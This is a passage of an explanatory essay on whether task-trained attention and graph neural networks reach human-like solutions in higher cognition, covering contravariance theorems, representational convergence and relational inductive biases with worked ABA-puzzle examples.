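# Will attention and graph networks trained on tasks reach human-like solutions in higher cognition?

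## The open question and the ideas behind it

Artificial neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units. Training changes the strengths of the connections until the network performs a task well. In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs had come to resemble the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, although the engineers who built them were aiming for accuracy. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) asked whether the same would happen with "higher" cognition, meaning tasks that require a person to combine familiar parts in new ways and fit what they see or hear to an internal model of the world.

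Ma and Peters put this question first in a list of open problems at the end of a paper on how cognitive scientists could use deep (many-layered) networks as models of human behaviour. It concerns two newer designs, attention and graph neural networks. Attention is an operation that uses learned matching to select which other items in the input each item takes information from. A graph neural network represents entities as nodes and relations as edges, and updates each node from its neighbours. Ma and Peters expected both designs to bring success on tasks in higher cognition, and asked: "Will these 'new' inductive biases similarly lead to coincidentally human-like solutions?"

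Ma and Peters do not define "coincidentally", but its meaning is fairly clear from the rest of the paper. They write that machine learning researchers often treat human performance merely as a benchmark and do not aim to make networks behave like people. The likeness in vision was a coincidence in that nobody had designed the networks to resemble the brain. Ma and Peters reasonably qualify the word with "partly", since they also describe deep networks as loosely inspired by biological ones.

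As expected, systems built on attention now do very demanding intellectual work, including research mathematics. The remaining question is how they do it and whether people do it the same way.

### The precedent in vision

These networks are task-optimised, meaning that engineers trained them to perform a task well and did not fit them to human behaviour or brain data. For most models in cognitive science, a researcher writes down the mental steps by hand and then fits a few parameters, typically fewer than 20, to each person's responses. If such a model matches the person, that is partly because the researcher fitted it to do so. A task-optimised network's resemblance to a brain attracted so much interest because no one had fitted the network to produce it.

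Many different solutions can fit the same training examples, so the examples alone do not determine what a network learns. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these solutions to others. For example, a person who draws a straight line through scattered points has a bias towards straight lines, since any number of curves would also fit. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, list several sources of bias, including the network's architecture, penalties on large connection strengths, the order of the training examples and the optimisation algorithm. A strong bias lets a network learn from fewer examples, but it excludes good solutions if it does not suit the task.

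Two architectural biases, convolution and hierarchy, were mostly responsible for the success of neural networks in vision. Convolution applies one small filter at every position in an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions mostly hold for photographs. Hierarchy means processing in stages, each working on the output of the one before, so later stages combine information from larger and larger regions.

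Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). After convolutional networks made their breakthrough in 2012, neuroscientists began comparing them with this stream. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) reviews the findings. Early layers of the trained networks came to respond to edges of particular orientations and spacings, much as V1 neurons do. Objects and categories that produced similar activity in deeper layers also tended to produce similar activity in the ventral stream. The best networks explained about 60% of the variance in the responses of IT neurons. Researchers disagree about how much these results prove, but the results are the precedent that Ma and Peters had in mind.

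### What higher cognition requires

A small puzzle shows what is different about higher cognition. Someone sees "ga ti ga" and must complete "dax wug ?". The answer is "dax", because the last syllable of the example repeats the first. If the example had been "ga ti ti", the answer would have been "wug". Psychologists write the two patterns as ABA and ABB.

Neither "dax" nor "wug" occurs in the example, so knowing which syllables tend to follow which doesn't help. The solver has to treat A and B as variables, roles that anything can fill. Variable binding is linking a role to whatever currently fills it. A is bound to "ga" in the example and to "dax" in the incomplete triple. Compositionality is building complex thoughts, sentences or tasks from reusable parts according to how the parts are arranged. The two rules are a simple example, since they arrange the same A and B differently. A closely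 related property, systematicity, means that the ability to handle one combination comes with the ability to handle related ones. Anyone who can complete "dax wug ?" by the ABA rule can also complete "wug dax ?".

Flexible mapping is the assignment of the same input to different variables or responses as the context requires. For example, "wug" is the right answer after "ga ti ti" but the wrong one after "ga ti ga". A network that has learned a fixed response to each input cannot do this. Ma and Peters saw this as a general weakness of deep networks, which are very good at learning which output goes with which input but have trouble learning models in which the same input can be assigned to different variables. They suggested attention and relational structure as possible remedies, but left open whether these would also make networks fit human behaviour better.

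The phrase "internal models of the world" in their question reflects an older idea, which Battaglia and colleagues trace to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that a mental model works because its parts relate to one another much as the parts of the process it imitates do. On this view, someone judging whether a stack of objects will topple would represent the objects and what rests on what, then work out the consequences. The ABA puzzle needs a very small model of this kind, with three positions and one relation of sameness.

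Researchers often use the puzzle because its content is arbitrary. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave it to Llama3-70B, an open language model, with tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. After two complete examples, the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment on networks trained specifically for a version with one example.

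The evidence that infants can solve the puzzle is weaker than its fame suggests. The puzzle became well known through a 1999 report that seven-month-old infants pick up such patterns from syllables and recognise them in new ones. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment closely with 96 infants in four laboratories and did not reproduce the effect. *ManyBabies 3*, a looser replication with 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, also found no evidence of rule learning, and its Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect. These results don't bear on adults, who find the puzzle easy, but they do mean that the puzzle shouldn't be taken as proof that people are born with machinery for rules.

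### Attention and message passing

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture of most of today's language models, and built it around attention. A transformer represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Three learned matrices turn this vector into three others: a query, which encodes what to look for, a key, against which other tokens' queries are matched, and a value, which holds the information on offer. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d numbers in each key, the operation is

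Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well the two match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradients too small for the network to learn from. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives each query positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

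Consider the sequence "ga ti ga", with d = 4. In this example, each syllable uses one vector as both its query and its key, (1, 1, 1, 1) for "ga" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "ti". The values encode only position, with (1, 0) for the first place and (0, 1) for the second. The third syllable attends only to the two before it.

- Its query matches the first syllable with a score of 4 and the second with a score of 0.
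- Division by √4 turns the scores into 2 and 0.
- Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12.
- The output is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12).

Without the division the weights would have been 0.98 and 0.02, a much harder choice.

For "ga ti ti" the same steps give (0.12, 0.88). If we replace "ga" with "dax", whose vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), and "ti" with "wug", whose vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), then "dax wug dax" gives (0.88, 0.12), the same output as "ga ti ga". The output shows that the third syllable matches the first, but not which syllable it was. These vectors are hand-picked, and a trained network may not learn anything like them, but they show why people hoped attention would help with variables.

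Graph neural networks start from a different picture. Battaglia and colleagues use the example of predicting where each planet in a solar system will be a moment from now. One function computes the pull of planet j on planet i, the pulls on planet i are added up, and another function combines the total with the planet's present state to give its new one. In general, if hᵢ is the vector at node i, one round of message passing is

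hᵢ′ = φ(hᵢ, Σⱼ ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ))

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i. The function ψ constructs a message from each neighbour, the sum collects the messages, and φ updates the node. Both functions are learned, and the network reuses them at every node and edge, so it can run on graphs of any size. Because a sum does not depend on order, the order in which the neighbours are listed makes no difference. After m rounds a node can have received information from nodes up to m edges away.

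Attention turns out to be a case of this. Treat each token as a node and connect every node to every other and to itself. Let the message from j to i consist of a number and a vector: the number aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), computed from the query of i and the key of j, and the vector vⱼ, the value of j. At the collecting step, add up the vectors weighted by their numbers and divide by the sum of the numbers:

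Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

This is the attention formula again, written for a single token. Battaglia and colleagues describe attention this way, and Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, extends the derivation to a whole transformer layer. There, φ stands for the rest of the layer, which adds the result to the token's old vector and processes each token separately. The edge weights are learned indirectly. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, and the network then computes new edge weights for each input.

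The correspondence also runs the other way. Restrict attention to a node's neighbours in some given graph, and the outcome is a graph attention network. So the mathematical difference between the two designs is small, and the practical one lies mostly in where the graph comes from. A transformer has every possible connection available and must learn which to use. A graph network usually receives its edges from the data or from the modeller, and a modeller who draws the right edges has already solved part of the problem. (Order needs separate treatment in a transformer: a fully connected graph has none, so Vaswani and colleagues add a code for position to each token's vector.)

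The two designs also had different motives, so Ma and Peters's word "coincidentally" fits human-like reasoning in a transformer better than in a graph network. Vaswani and colleagues preferred attention to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, because attention needs less computation per layer for sentences of ordinary length, does more work in parallel, and gives a shorter path between distant words. None of these reasons concerns the brain. Battaglia and colleagues wanted machines with human-like abilities, and they argued for graph networks partly from human psychology, because people understand complex systems as entities and their interactions.

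### Behaviour, representation and algorithm

A human-like solution is an internal procedure that matches the human one, and equal accuracy does not establish that match. The ABA puzzle, for example, can be solved in at least two ways. One is to label the syllables of the example with variables to get the pattern A, B, A, then label "dax" as A and "wug" as B, predict that A comes next, and look up what A stands for. The other is to notice that the last syllable of the example copies the one two places back, and to do the same again. Both procedures give the right answer to every puzzle of this form. They give different answers only if the spacing changes, for instance when a filler is added. Given "dax um wug ?", the first procedure produces "dax" and the second produces "um".

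Resemblance in behaviour means that the person and the network give the same responses. It becomes more informative as the comparison includes errors, reaction times and the course of learning, as Ma and Peters recommend. Resemblance in representation means that the two systems organise their internal activity in the same way, for instance by separating the role a syllable plays from the syllable itself. Resemblance in algorithm means that both go through the same steps. Likeness in one respect is weak evidence for likeness in the others. Two systems could hold the same information about roles but use it differently, and Ma and Peters list as an open question how far models can agree in detailed behaviour while using very different algorithms.

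Representational similarity analysis, one of the two main methods for comparing representations, tests whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. For each pair, researchers measure how similar a system's two responses are, then check whether the resulting table of similarities agrees with the other system's. One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues, for example, compared activity in Llama3-70B with the patterns expected if the model encoded roles and if it encoded tokens.

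An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. Researchers judge it by how well it predicts brain activity for inputs that weren't used to fit it. Saxe and colleagues consider it the looser of the two tests, because it can succeed even when the brain's and the network's activity patterns differ widely in how many units are active or how many dimensions they span.

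Correlations like these are not enough to establish which algorithm a network uses, so researchers intervene on its internal activity. In activation patching, they copy activity from one run of the network into another and see what changes. Yang and colleagues used pairs of sequences such as "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga", which both end in "ga" but give it a different role. If copying activity from one run into the other switches the answer to the one that the other sequence's rule requires, the copied activity carried the role and the network was using it. Nobody can do this to a human brain with comparable precision, so a claim that a network shares the human algorithm always depends on a theory of what the human algorithm is.

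### Coincidental and principled resemblance

Ma and Peters use "coincidentally" to describe the designers' intentions. To judge how much a resemblance matters, it is more useful to ask what it depends on. A resemblance is coincidental in this stricter sense if it depends on incidental choices of design or measurement and disappears when those choices change. It is principled if it follows from constraints that people and networks share, which lets us predict where new matches will and will not appear.

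A similarity between networks and brains can have a principled explanation even if nobody planned it. Ma and Peters offer one for vision. They write that the networks probably match the ventral stream because evolution and development optimised it for object recognition, the same task engineers trained the networks on. If this is right, the engineers were lucky only in choosing that task and a few architectural biases, and the match followed from those choices. It also implies that a network trained on a task the brain never had to adapt to should match the brain less well, which researchers can test.

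The same reasoning applies to the syllables. Suppose people and a transformer trained on ABA and ABB puzzles both keep roles and syllables separate. If the match is coincidental, it may disappear with a different random starting point, a larger vocabulary or another measure of similarity. If it is principled, because separating them is the only efficient way to solve puzzles with arbitrary syllables, then networks with quite different designs should also separate them, and a transformer that can predict its training sequences from familiar pairs of syllables should not need to.

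## The view that hard tasks force different systems towards one solution

A resemblance between people and networks would have a principled explanation if the task allowed few solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. They named this inverse relation contravariance.

On this view, task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, so the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Evolution and engineers both had to find a solution in the smaller set, which would explain why convolutional networks came to resemble the ventral stream.

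Cao and Yamins regard the principle as a tautology and its use as a heuristic. They do not hold that every task has a unique solution, and they allow that some brain structures may be accidents of evolution, which a network trained on the same task need not share. The substantive claim is that tasks such as object recognition are hard enough to leave only similar solutions. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a smaller set of solutions can still include very different ones.

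### One function, many circuits

A version of the ABA puzzle with only two syllables shows how much a task can constrain its solution. Coding "ga" as 0 and "ti" as 1 turns a triple of syllables into three binary inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. There are 2³ = 8 triples, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each input-output pair that the task fixes halves the number of functions left.

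Suppose the task is to output 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. Only four of the eight triples have one of these patterns, so 16 functions fit the task. One outputs 1 when the third syllable differs from the first, and another outputs 1 when the third syllable repeats the second. For "ga ga ga", the first function outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. If the task specifies the output for all eight triples, only one function fits. Suppose it is the one that outputs 1 when the third syllable differs from the first.

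The behaviour is now settled, but the way a network produces it is not. Many networks use units that compute ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Here are two networks, each with two such units, that compute the remaining function:

- The comparing network: ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁)
- The counting network: ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1)

| First and third syllables | Activity in the comparing network | Activity in the counting network | Output of both |
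|---|---|---|---|
| ga, ga | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| ga, ti | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| ti, ga | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| ti, ti | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The comparing network responds identically to the two pairs of equal syllables and differently to the two unequal pairs. The counting network does the reverse. No regression of any kind could convert one network's activity into the other's.

Training also produces this sort of variety. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit networks on the same two-input function, exclusive or (XOR). Different random starting points led to six distinct solutions in two families, and the two families' similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated.

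The task becomes harder, in Cao and Yamins's sense, if the inputs include sounds between "ga" and "ti", coded as numbers between 0 and 1, and the output must be 0 whenever the first and third sounds are the same. When both of those sounds are 0.5, the comparing network outputs 0 but the counting network outputs 1, so the counting solution no longer works.

A network's internal activity can still vary even if the task fixes the output for every possible input. For example, we could add a unit to the comparing network that computes ReLU(10x₂) and give its outgoing connection a strength of 0. The output would never change, but the middle syllable, which is irrelevant to the task, would dominate the network's internal activity, and representational similarity analysis would pick up little else.

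The same freedom makes it hard to say which algorithm a given network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed 56 logical formulas for XOR with at most three levels. They then exhaustively searched a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average they could read each one as a circuit of logic gates in more than 500 ways. When they trained networks on several functions at once, the number of possible readings fell, as contravariance would suggest, but only up to four functions, and it never reached one.

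### The contravariance theorems

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the informal argument into theorems about networks of ReLU units and networks of softplus units, which compute log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. The theorems rely on an assumption called minimality, which links the function a network computes to how the network implements it. Roughly, a layer is minimal if each unit's contribution can be distinguished from those of the others.

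A simpler condition applies to single units. A ReLU unit is "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the point where it switches on and the next layer depends on its output. The idle unit added to the comparing network meets neither condition. A softplus unit has no sharp switching point, so it is used if its input varies, the next layer depends on its output, and no other units duplicate it or cancel its curvature. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's hardness by the smallest number of used units, m, that a layer of a given architecture needs to bring the error down to a chosen level.

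They distinguish two kinds of agreement. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) converts one network's activity into the other's without losing information. The networks are strongly aligned if their units can be paired one-to-one, with the same activity in both units of each pair. Paired ReLU units may differ by a scale factor, while softplus units must match exactly. Encoding models are usually linear, so they test for something close to weak alignment.

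According to the basic theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has its own counterpart in the other network. So if the task requires m units in a layer of d, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if the task requires 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80% must match.

The proof for ReLU uses the creases in a network's output, which form where its units switch on. When the output is plotted as a surface over the first and third sounds, the comparing network has a crease along the line x₁ = x₃, and the counting network has one along x₁ + x₃ = 1. An affine map can tilt, stretch or shift a surface, but it cannot add or remove a crease. If two networks match up to affine maps both before and after the units act, their creases must lie in the same places, and each crease can be traced to the unit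 that made it. The proof for softplus uses curvature instead.

This theorem assumes weak alignment at both layers. To explain where that alignment comes from, Yamins and Nayebi prove that it "zippers" back from the output. Suppose the outputs of two minimal networks agree up to an affine map. If their last hidden layers were organised differently, the nonlinear units would generally turn that difference into a difference in output. The last hidden layers must therefore match, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

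The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues reported in 2025 when they compared image-recognition networks trained from different random starting points. The networks were close to linear agreement before each nonlinear step, moved apart after it, and came back together at the next layer.

Zippering has exceptions, in which different hidden layers happen to give exactly the same result. Yamins and Nayebi show that in minimal networks these exceptions have measure zero, so randomly chosen connection strengths have zero probability of producing one. But training does not choose connection strengths at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for it to favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

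Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let e be the mismatch at the output, let L be the most by which a mismatch can grow with each step back, and let θ be the required quality of match, where 1 is perfect. If L is the same at every layer, the share of matching units k steps back is at least

1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

With e = 0.01, L = 2, d = 100 and θ = 0.9, the guaranteed share is about 90% five layers back and 59% six layers back. There is no guarantee seven layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so it is unclear how deep into a large network the result extends.

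An earlier theorem established a looser kind of agreement. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An agent's regret is the share of the achievable success that it misses. Nayebi proves that if two agents' average regret on the same bets approaches zero, and each agent's memory keeps only the distinctions that matter for those bets, then an invertible mapping links their memory states. But an invertible mapping can be arbitrary, so two systems related in that way could look unrelated under every standard method of comparison. Yamins and Nayebi show that for minimal ReLU and softplus networks the mapping is affine and matches individual units one to one. If that holds at every layer, the two networks also go through the same intermediate steps, so they resemble each other in algorithm as well as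 representation.

The results carry over to transformers, except that the individual numbers in the residual stream need not match between networks. The residual stream is a running total for each token, to which each layer adds its results. Weak alignment still passes through it from layer to layer. Units in the attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) and in the ordinary ReLU or softplus layers between them do have counterparts in the other network. This gives a way to compare two transformers, but comparing a transformer with people would need an account of what in the brain corresponds to an attention head. Yamins and Nayebi regard the relation between transformers and neuroscience as an open question.

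### The same function with different representations

How much depends on minimality is clear from Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, which analyses two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activity is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity and leaves the function alone. Braun and colleagues derived the complete set of solutions and found that the hidden activity can take almost any form. In one of their solutions it traces the outline of an elephant. They also trained a ReLU network to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

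Brains and trained networks often have representations that reflect the task, so Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would explain this. They found that robustness to noise in the connections requires such representations, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. For example, suppose two connections in a row have strengths w₁ and w₂ whose product must be 1. If small independent noise of variance s affects each one, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about s(w₁² + w₂²). This error is about 50 times larger when the strengths are 10 and 0.1 than when both are 1. In a full network, the solutions that best withstand such noise all have the same similarity table, which the training data determine.

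Brains have noisy synapses, and engineers often penalise large connection strengths, which has a similar effect. This could make networks resemble brains in a principled way, but because of a shared constraint on implementation rather than the difficulty of the task. The match might also be imperfect, because noise in the connections and a penalty on their size each select a unique similarity table, and Braun and colleagues show that the two tables can differ even for the same function.

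Theiss and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that units can be added, duplicated or rescaled without changing the function, and that wider networks allow a wider range of similarity scores. When there are few test inputs relative to input dimensions, as is common with images, a sufficiently wide network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect positive or negative correlation with any reference, including brain data. They concluded that contravariance need not hold for networks with more units than they need. Engineers tend to build larger networks for harder tasks, so the set of implementations may not shrink as difficulty grows. Méloux and colleagues found that as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

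Yamins and Nayebi reply to this work. They accept that duplicated or idle units can distort a similarity table. They divide the table into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it does not, and prove that the core obeys their theorem even when the remainder outweighs it. They also argue that the number of units a task requires relative to the width of a layer matters more than the total number of connections. They think this ratio may be moderate or high in large models, because larger models keep getting better at predicting text. That evidence is indirect, since a larger network can make fewer errors and still have many idle units. Narrowing or pruning the layers until performance drops would be a better test, as Yamins and Nayebi suggest.

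Experiments on recurrent networks give contravariance qualified support. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks from neuroscience. More complex tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more alike but their connection strengths less alike. This is consistent with the theory, because many sets of connections can implement the same dynamics.

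Networks may also agree because training tends to find the same solution first, even though others exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a procedure that penalises a network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of networks trained earlier. The penalised networks found quite different solutions to classic laboratory tasks, and some of these solutions worked better than the usual ones under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. At least for these tasks, part of the usual agreement comes from the training method. Contravariance predicts that the procedure will fail on a sufficiently hard task, so applying it to harder tasks would be a good way to test the theory.

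### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if they differ in architecture, training data and type of input. The proposed reason is that images and text are both products of the same world, so a good model of either must capture that world's structure. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this from contravariance, which predicts very close agreement between two solutions to the same task. The Platonic hypothesis predicts much weaker, though still surprisingly high, agreement between solutions to different tasks. Support for it comes mostly from measurements rather than theorems.

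Those measurements are in dispute. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers combine scores from many layers. They corrected for this by using shuffled data to calculate how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but larger models still matched more closely in which items were nearest neighbours. Two models can have the same nearest neighbours even if the distances between items differ. For example, both might place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "car", but at distances of 1 and 10 in one model and 4 and 5 in the other.

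Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend because it was applied to the maximum score over all layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, which is therefore too strong for anything beyond agreement about neighbours. It also notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and proposes a more task-based analysis, which would bring the hypothesis closer to contravariance.

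*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if capable models approach an ideal representation that brains share, whatever makes models converge should also make them more like brains. Better models tend to predict brain activity better in vision, hearing and language, though such correlations can have other causes. Even if the hypothesis is true, it has limited bearing on the ABA puzzle, because the syllables are arbitrary and two systems could agree about which of them are neighbours but still bind them to roles differently.

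### Whether the argument applies to higher cognition

The theorems apply to brains only if brains are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that they are, because idle neurons waste energy and evolution would tend to remove them. But biologists have found that circuits with considerably different structures can behave almost identically, a property called degeneracy. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same property in trained networks and links it to the view that degeneracy makes biological circuits robust and adaptable. Braun and colleagues also cite evidence from several species that neural responses to a stimulus drift over time while perception and behaviour stay the same. Having several different mechanisms for the same job would weaken the argument more than having spare copies of a neuron, because a linear comparison can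 discount the copies.

The argument also requires people and models to face the same task. This is a reasonable approximation for recognising objects at a glance, but it is doubtful for higher cognition, because language models learn mainly by predicting text, while people learn to reason by acting, talking and being corrected. Predicting text may be the harder task, since it includes predicting the answers to puzzles. By Cao and Yamins's definition, language models would then belong to a small subset of the systems that can solve the puzzles. People would lie outside that subset, because they cannot predict text as language models do, and nothing in the argument implies that they are near it. Nayebi makes the related point that success on a set of tasks can only force an agent to make the distinctions that those tasks test.

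Hardness is difficult to measure. The number m depends on the architecture and the layer, and Yamins and Nayebi leave measuring it for real-world tasks to future work. Hardness in this sense also has little to do with how difficult a person finds a task. The comparing network's output has a single crease, so m is 1, and the two-syllable puzzle is about as easy as a nonlinear task can be, even when it includes the sounds in between. Psychologists simplify their puzzles to isolate one ability at a time. Cao and Yamins advise against this and recommend complex, natural tasks, because simplified ones allow too many solutions. Contravariance is therefore a poor explanation when a network solves a simple puzzle the way people do, and the network's architecture or training is a more likely one.

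## The view that attention and graph structure favour human-like solutions

If the task doesn't determine which solution a network finds, the network's architecture might. On this view, networks will reason like people if their designers build in the right assumptions about objects and relations, much as they built in assumptions about images by using convolution.

Battaglia and colleagues gave an early statement of this view. Their goal was combinatorial generalisation, the ability to reach new conclusions from familiar parts. For example, someone can plan a trip to an unfamiliar city by combining familiar routines, such as taking a plane and eating at a restaurant. They argued that machines need relational inductive biases to do this, which they loosely described as constraints on how entities interact in a learning process. A fully connected layer has only a weak bias, because every input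 can affect every output. Convolution limits interaction to neighbouring pixels, and a graph network limits it to the edges it is given.

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, proposed further biases for the conscious, step-by-step thinking that people can put into words. One example is the assumption that knowledge consists of general rules, each relating only a few abstract variables. They call biases "training data in disguise", which implies that data can make up for a missing bias, and they accept that the advantage may shrink on very large datasets. They still expected more data and computing power to be insufficient without additional biases. Systems built on ordinary attention have since reached research mathematics, which is evidence against that claim as far as ability is concerned. The case for relational architectures now depends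 mainly on how little data they need and whether they resemble people.

Discussions of these architectures often run together three different claims:

- **Expression:** some setting of the connection strengths makes the network compute the solution.
- **Efficiency:** training finds such a setting from fewer examples than other networks need.
- **Matching people:** the solution resembles the human one in behaviour, representation or algorithm.

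A network may be able to express a solution but need billions of examples to learn it. Needing few examples doesn't make a solution human-like either. A conventional sorting program needs none, but may sort cards in a way that no person would.

### The relational bottleneck

Battaglia and colleagues were mostly concerned with which items exchange information, whereas the relational bottleneck limits what information they exchange. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines the bottleneck as any mechanism that allows only relations to pass from perception to later reasoning.

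Their formulation comes from information theory. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, and Z a compressed version of X that the network uses to predict Y. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about X. The best Z minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term penalises Z for keeping details of the input, the second rewards it for keeping what the answer depends on, and β sets their relative weight.

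Suppose the input is an ABA or ABB triple made from 100 syllables, with all triples equally likely, and the task is to name the pattern. There are 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800 triples, so a full copy of the input contains about 14.3 bits. The answer contains only 1 bit. With β = 2, three choices of Z score as follows:

- A full copy of the triple scores 14.3 − 2 = 12.3.
- A Z that keeps nothing scores 0.
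- A Z that records only which positions hold the same syllable scores 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest possible score.

The last of these compares the first syllable with the second, the first with the third, and the second with the third, writing 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". Every ABA triple becomes (0, 1, 0) and every ABB triple (0, 0, 1). Webb and colleagues call a task relational if, as here, a set of relations contains everything the answer depends on and nothing else.

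Finding the best Z from data is usually hard, so they suggest building the restriction into the architecture. The network compares each pair of items by taking the dot product of their vectors, and passes only the results to the part that learns the rule. That part receives no information specific to "ga", so its input is the same for "ga ti ga" as for "dax wug dax". Whatever it learns from the first triple therefore applies to the second without further training.

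Webb and colleagues review an experiment on identity rules such as ABA, with 100 possible objects. Most standard networks did well if they had seen all the objects in training. When the researchers withheld 95 objects and tested the networks on those, only the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) generalised well. The ESBN is a recurrent network with an external memory and a relational bottleneck.

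However, the bottleneck does not guarantee this result. If "ga" and "ti" have a dot product of 0.31 and no other pair does, that number identifies the pair, and later layers could memorise it. The network must also represent unfamiliar syllables with vectors different enough to tell apart. To complete "dax wug ?", it can use relations to work out that the answer is the syllable in first place, but it needs some other route to retrieve "dax".

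### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, applied the bottleneck to attention in a module called the Abstractor. In ordinary attention the values come from the items themselves, so the output mixes information about how items relate with information about what they are. Relational cross-attention replaces the values V with symbols S. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the two operations are

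Ordinary attention: softmax(QKᵀ) V

Relational cross-attention: σ(QKᵀ) S

A symbol is a vector that identifies an item, in the simplest case by its position, without describing it. The function σ can be softmax or a function that acts on each score separately. The earlier attention calculation was a case of relational cross-attention because its values encoded only position, so it gave "ga ti ga" and "dax wug dax" the same output.

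Because queries and keys can differ, the Abstractor can also represent relations that have a direction, such as "greater than". Suppose the items are numbers, and each number x has the query (x, 1) and the key (1, −x). The score of x against y is then x − y. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns large positive scores into nearly 1, large negative scores into nearly 0, and a score of 0 into 0.5. The symbols for the three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

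| Position | First sequence | Second sequence | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | (1, 0.5, 1) |
| 3 | 50 | 41 | (1, 0, 0.5) |

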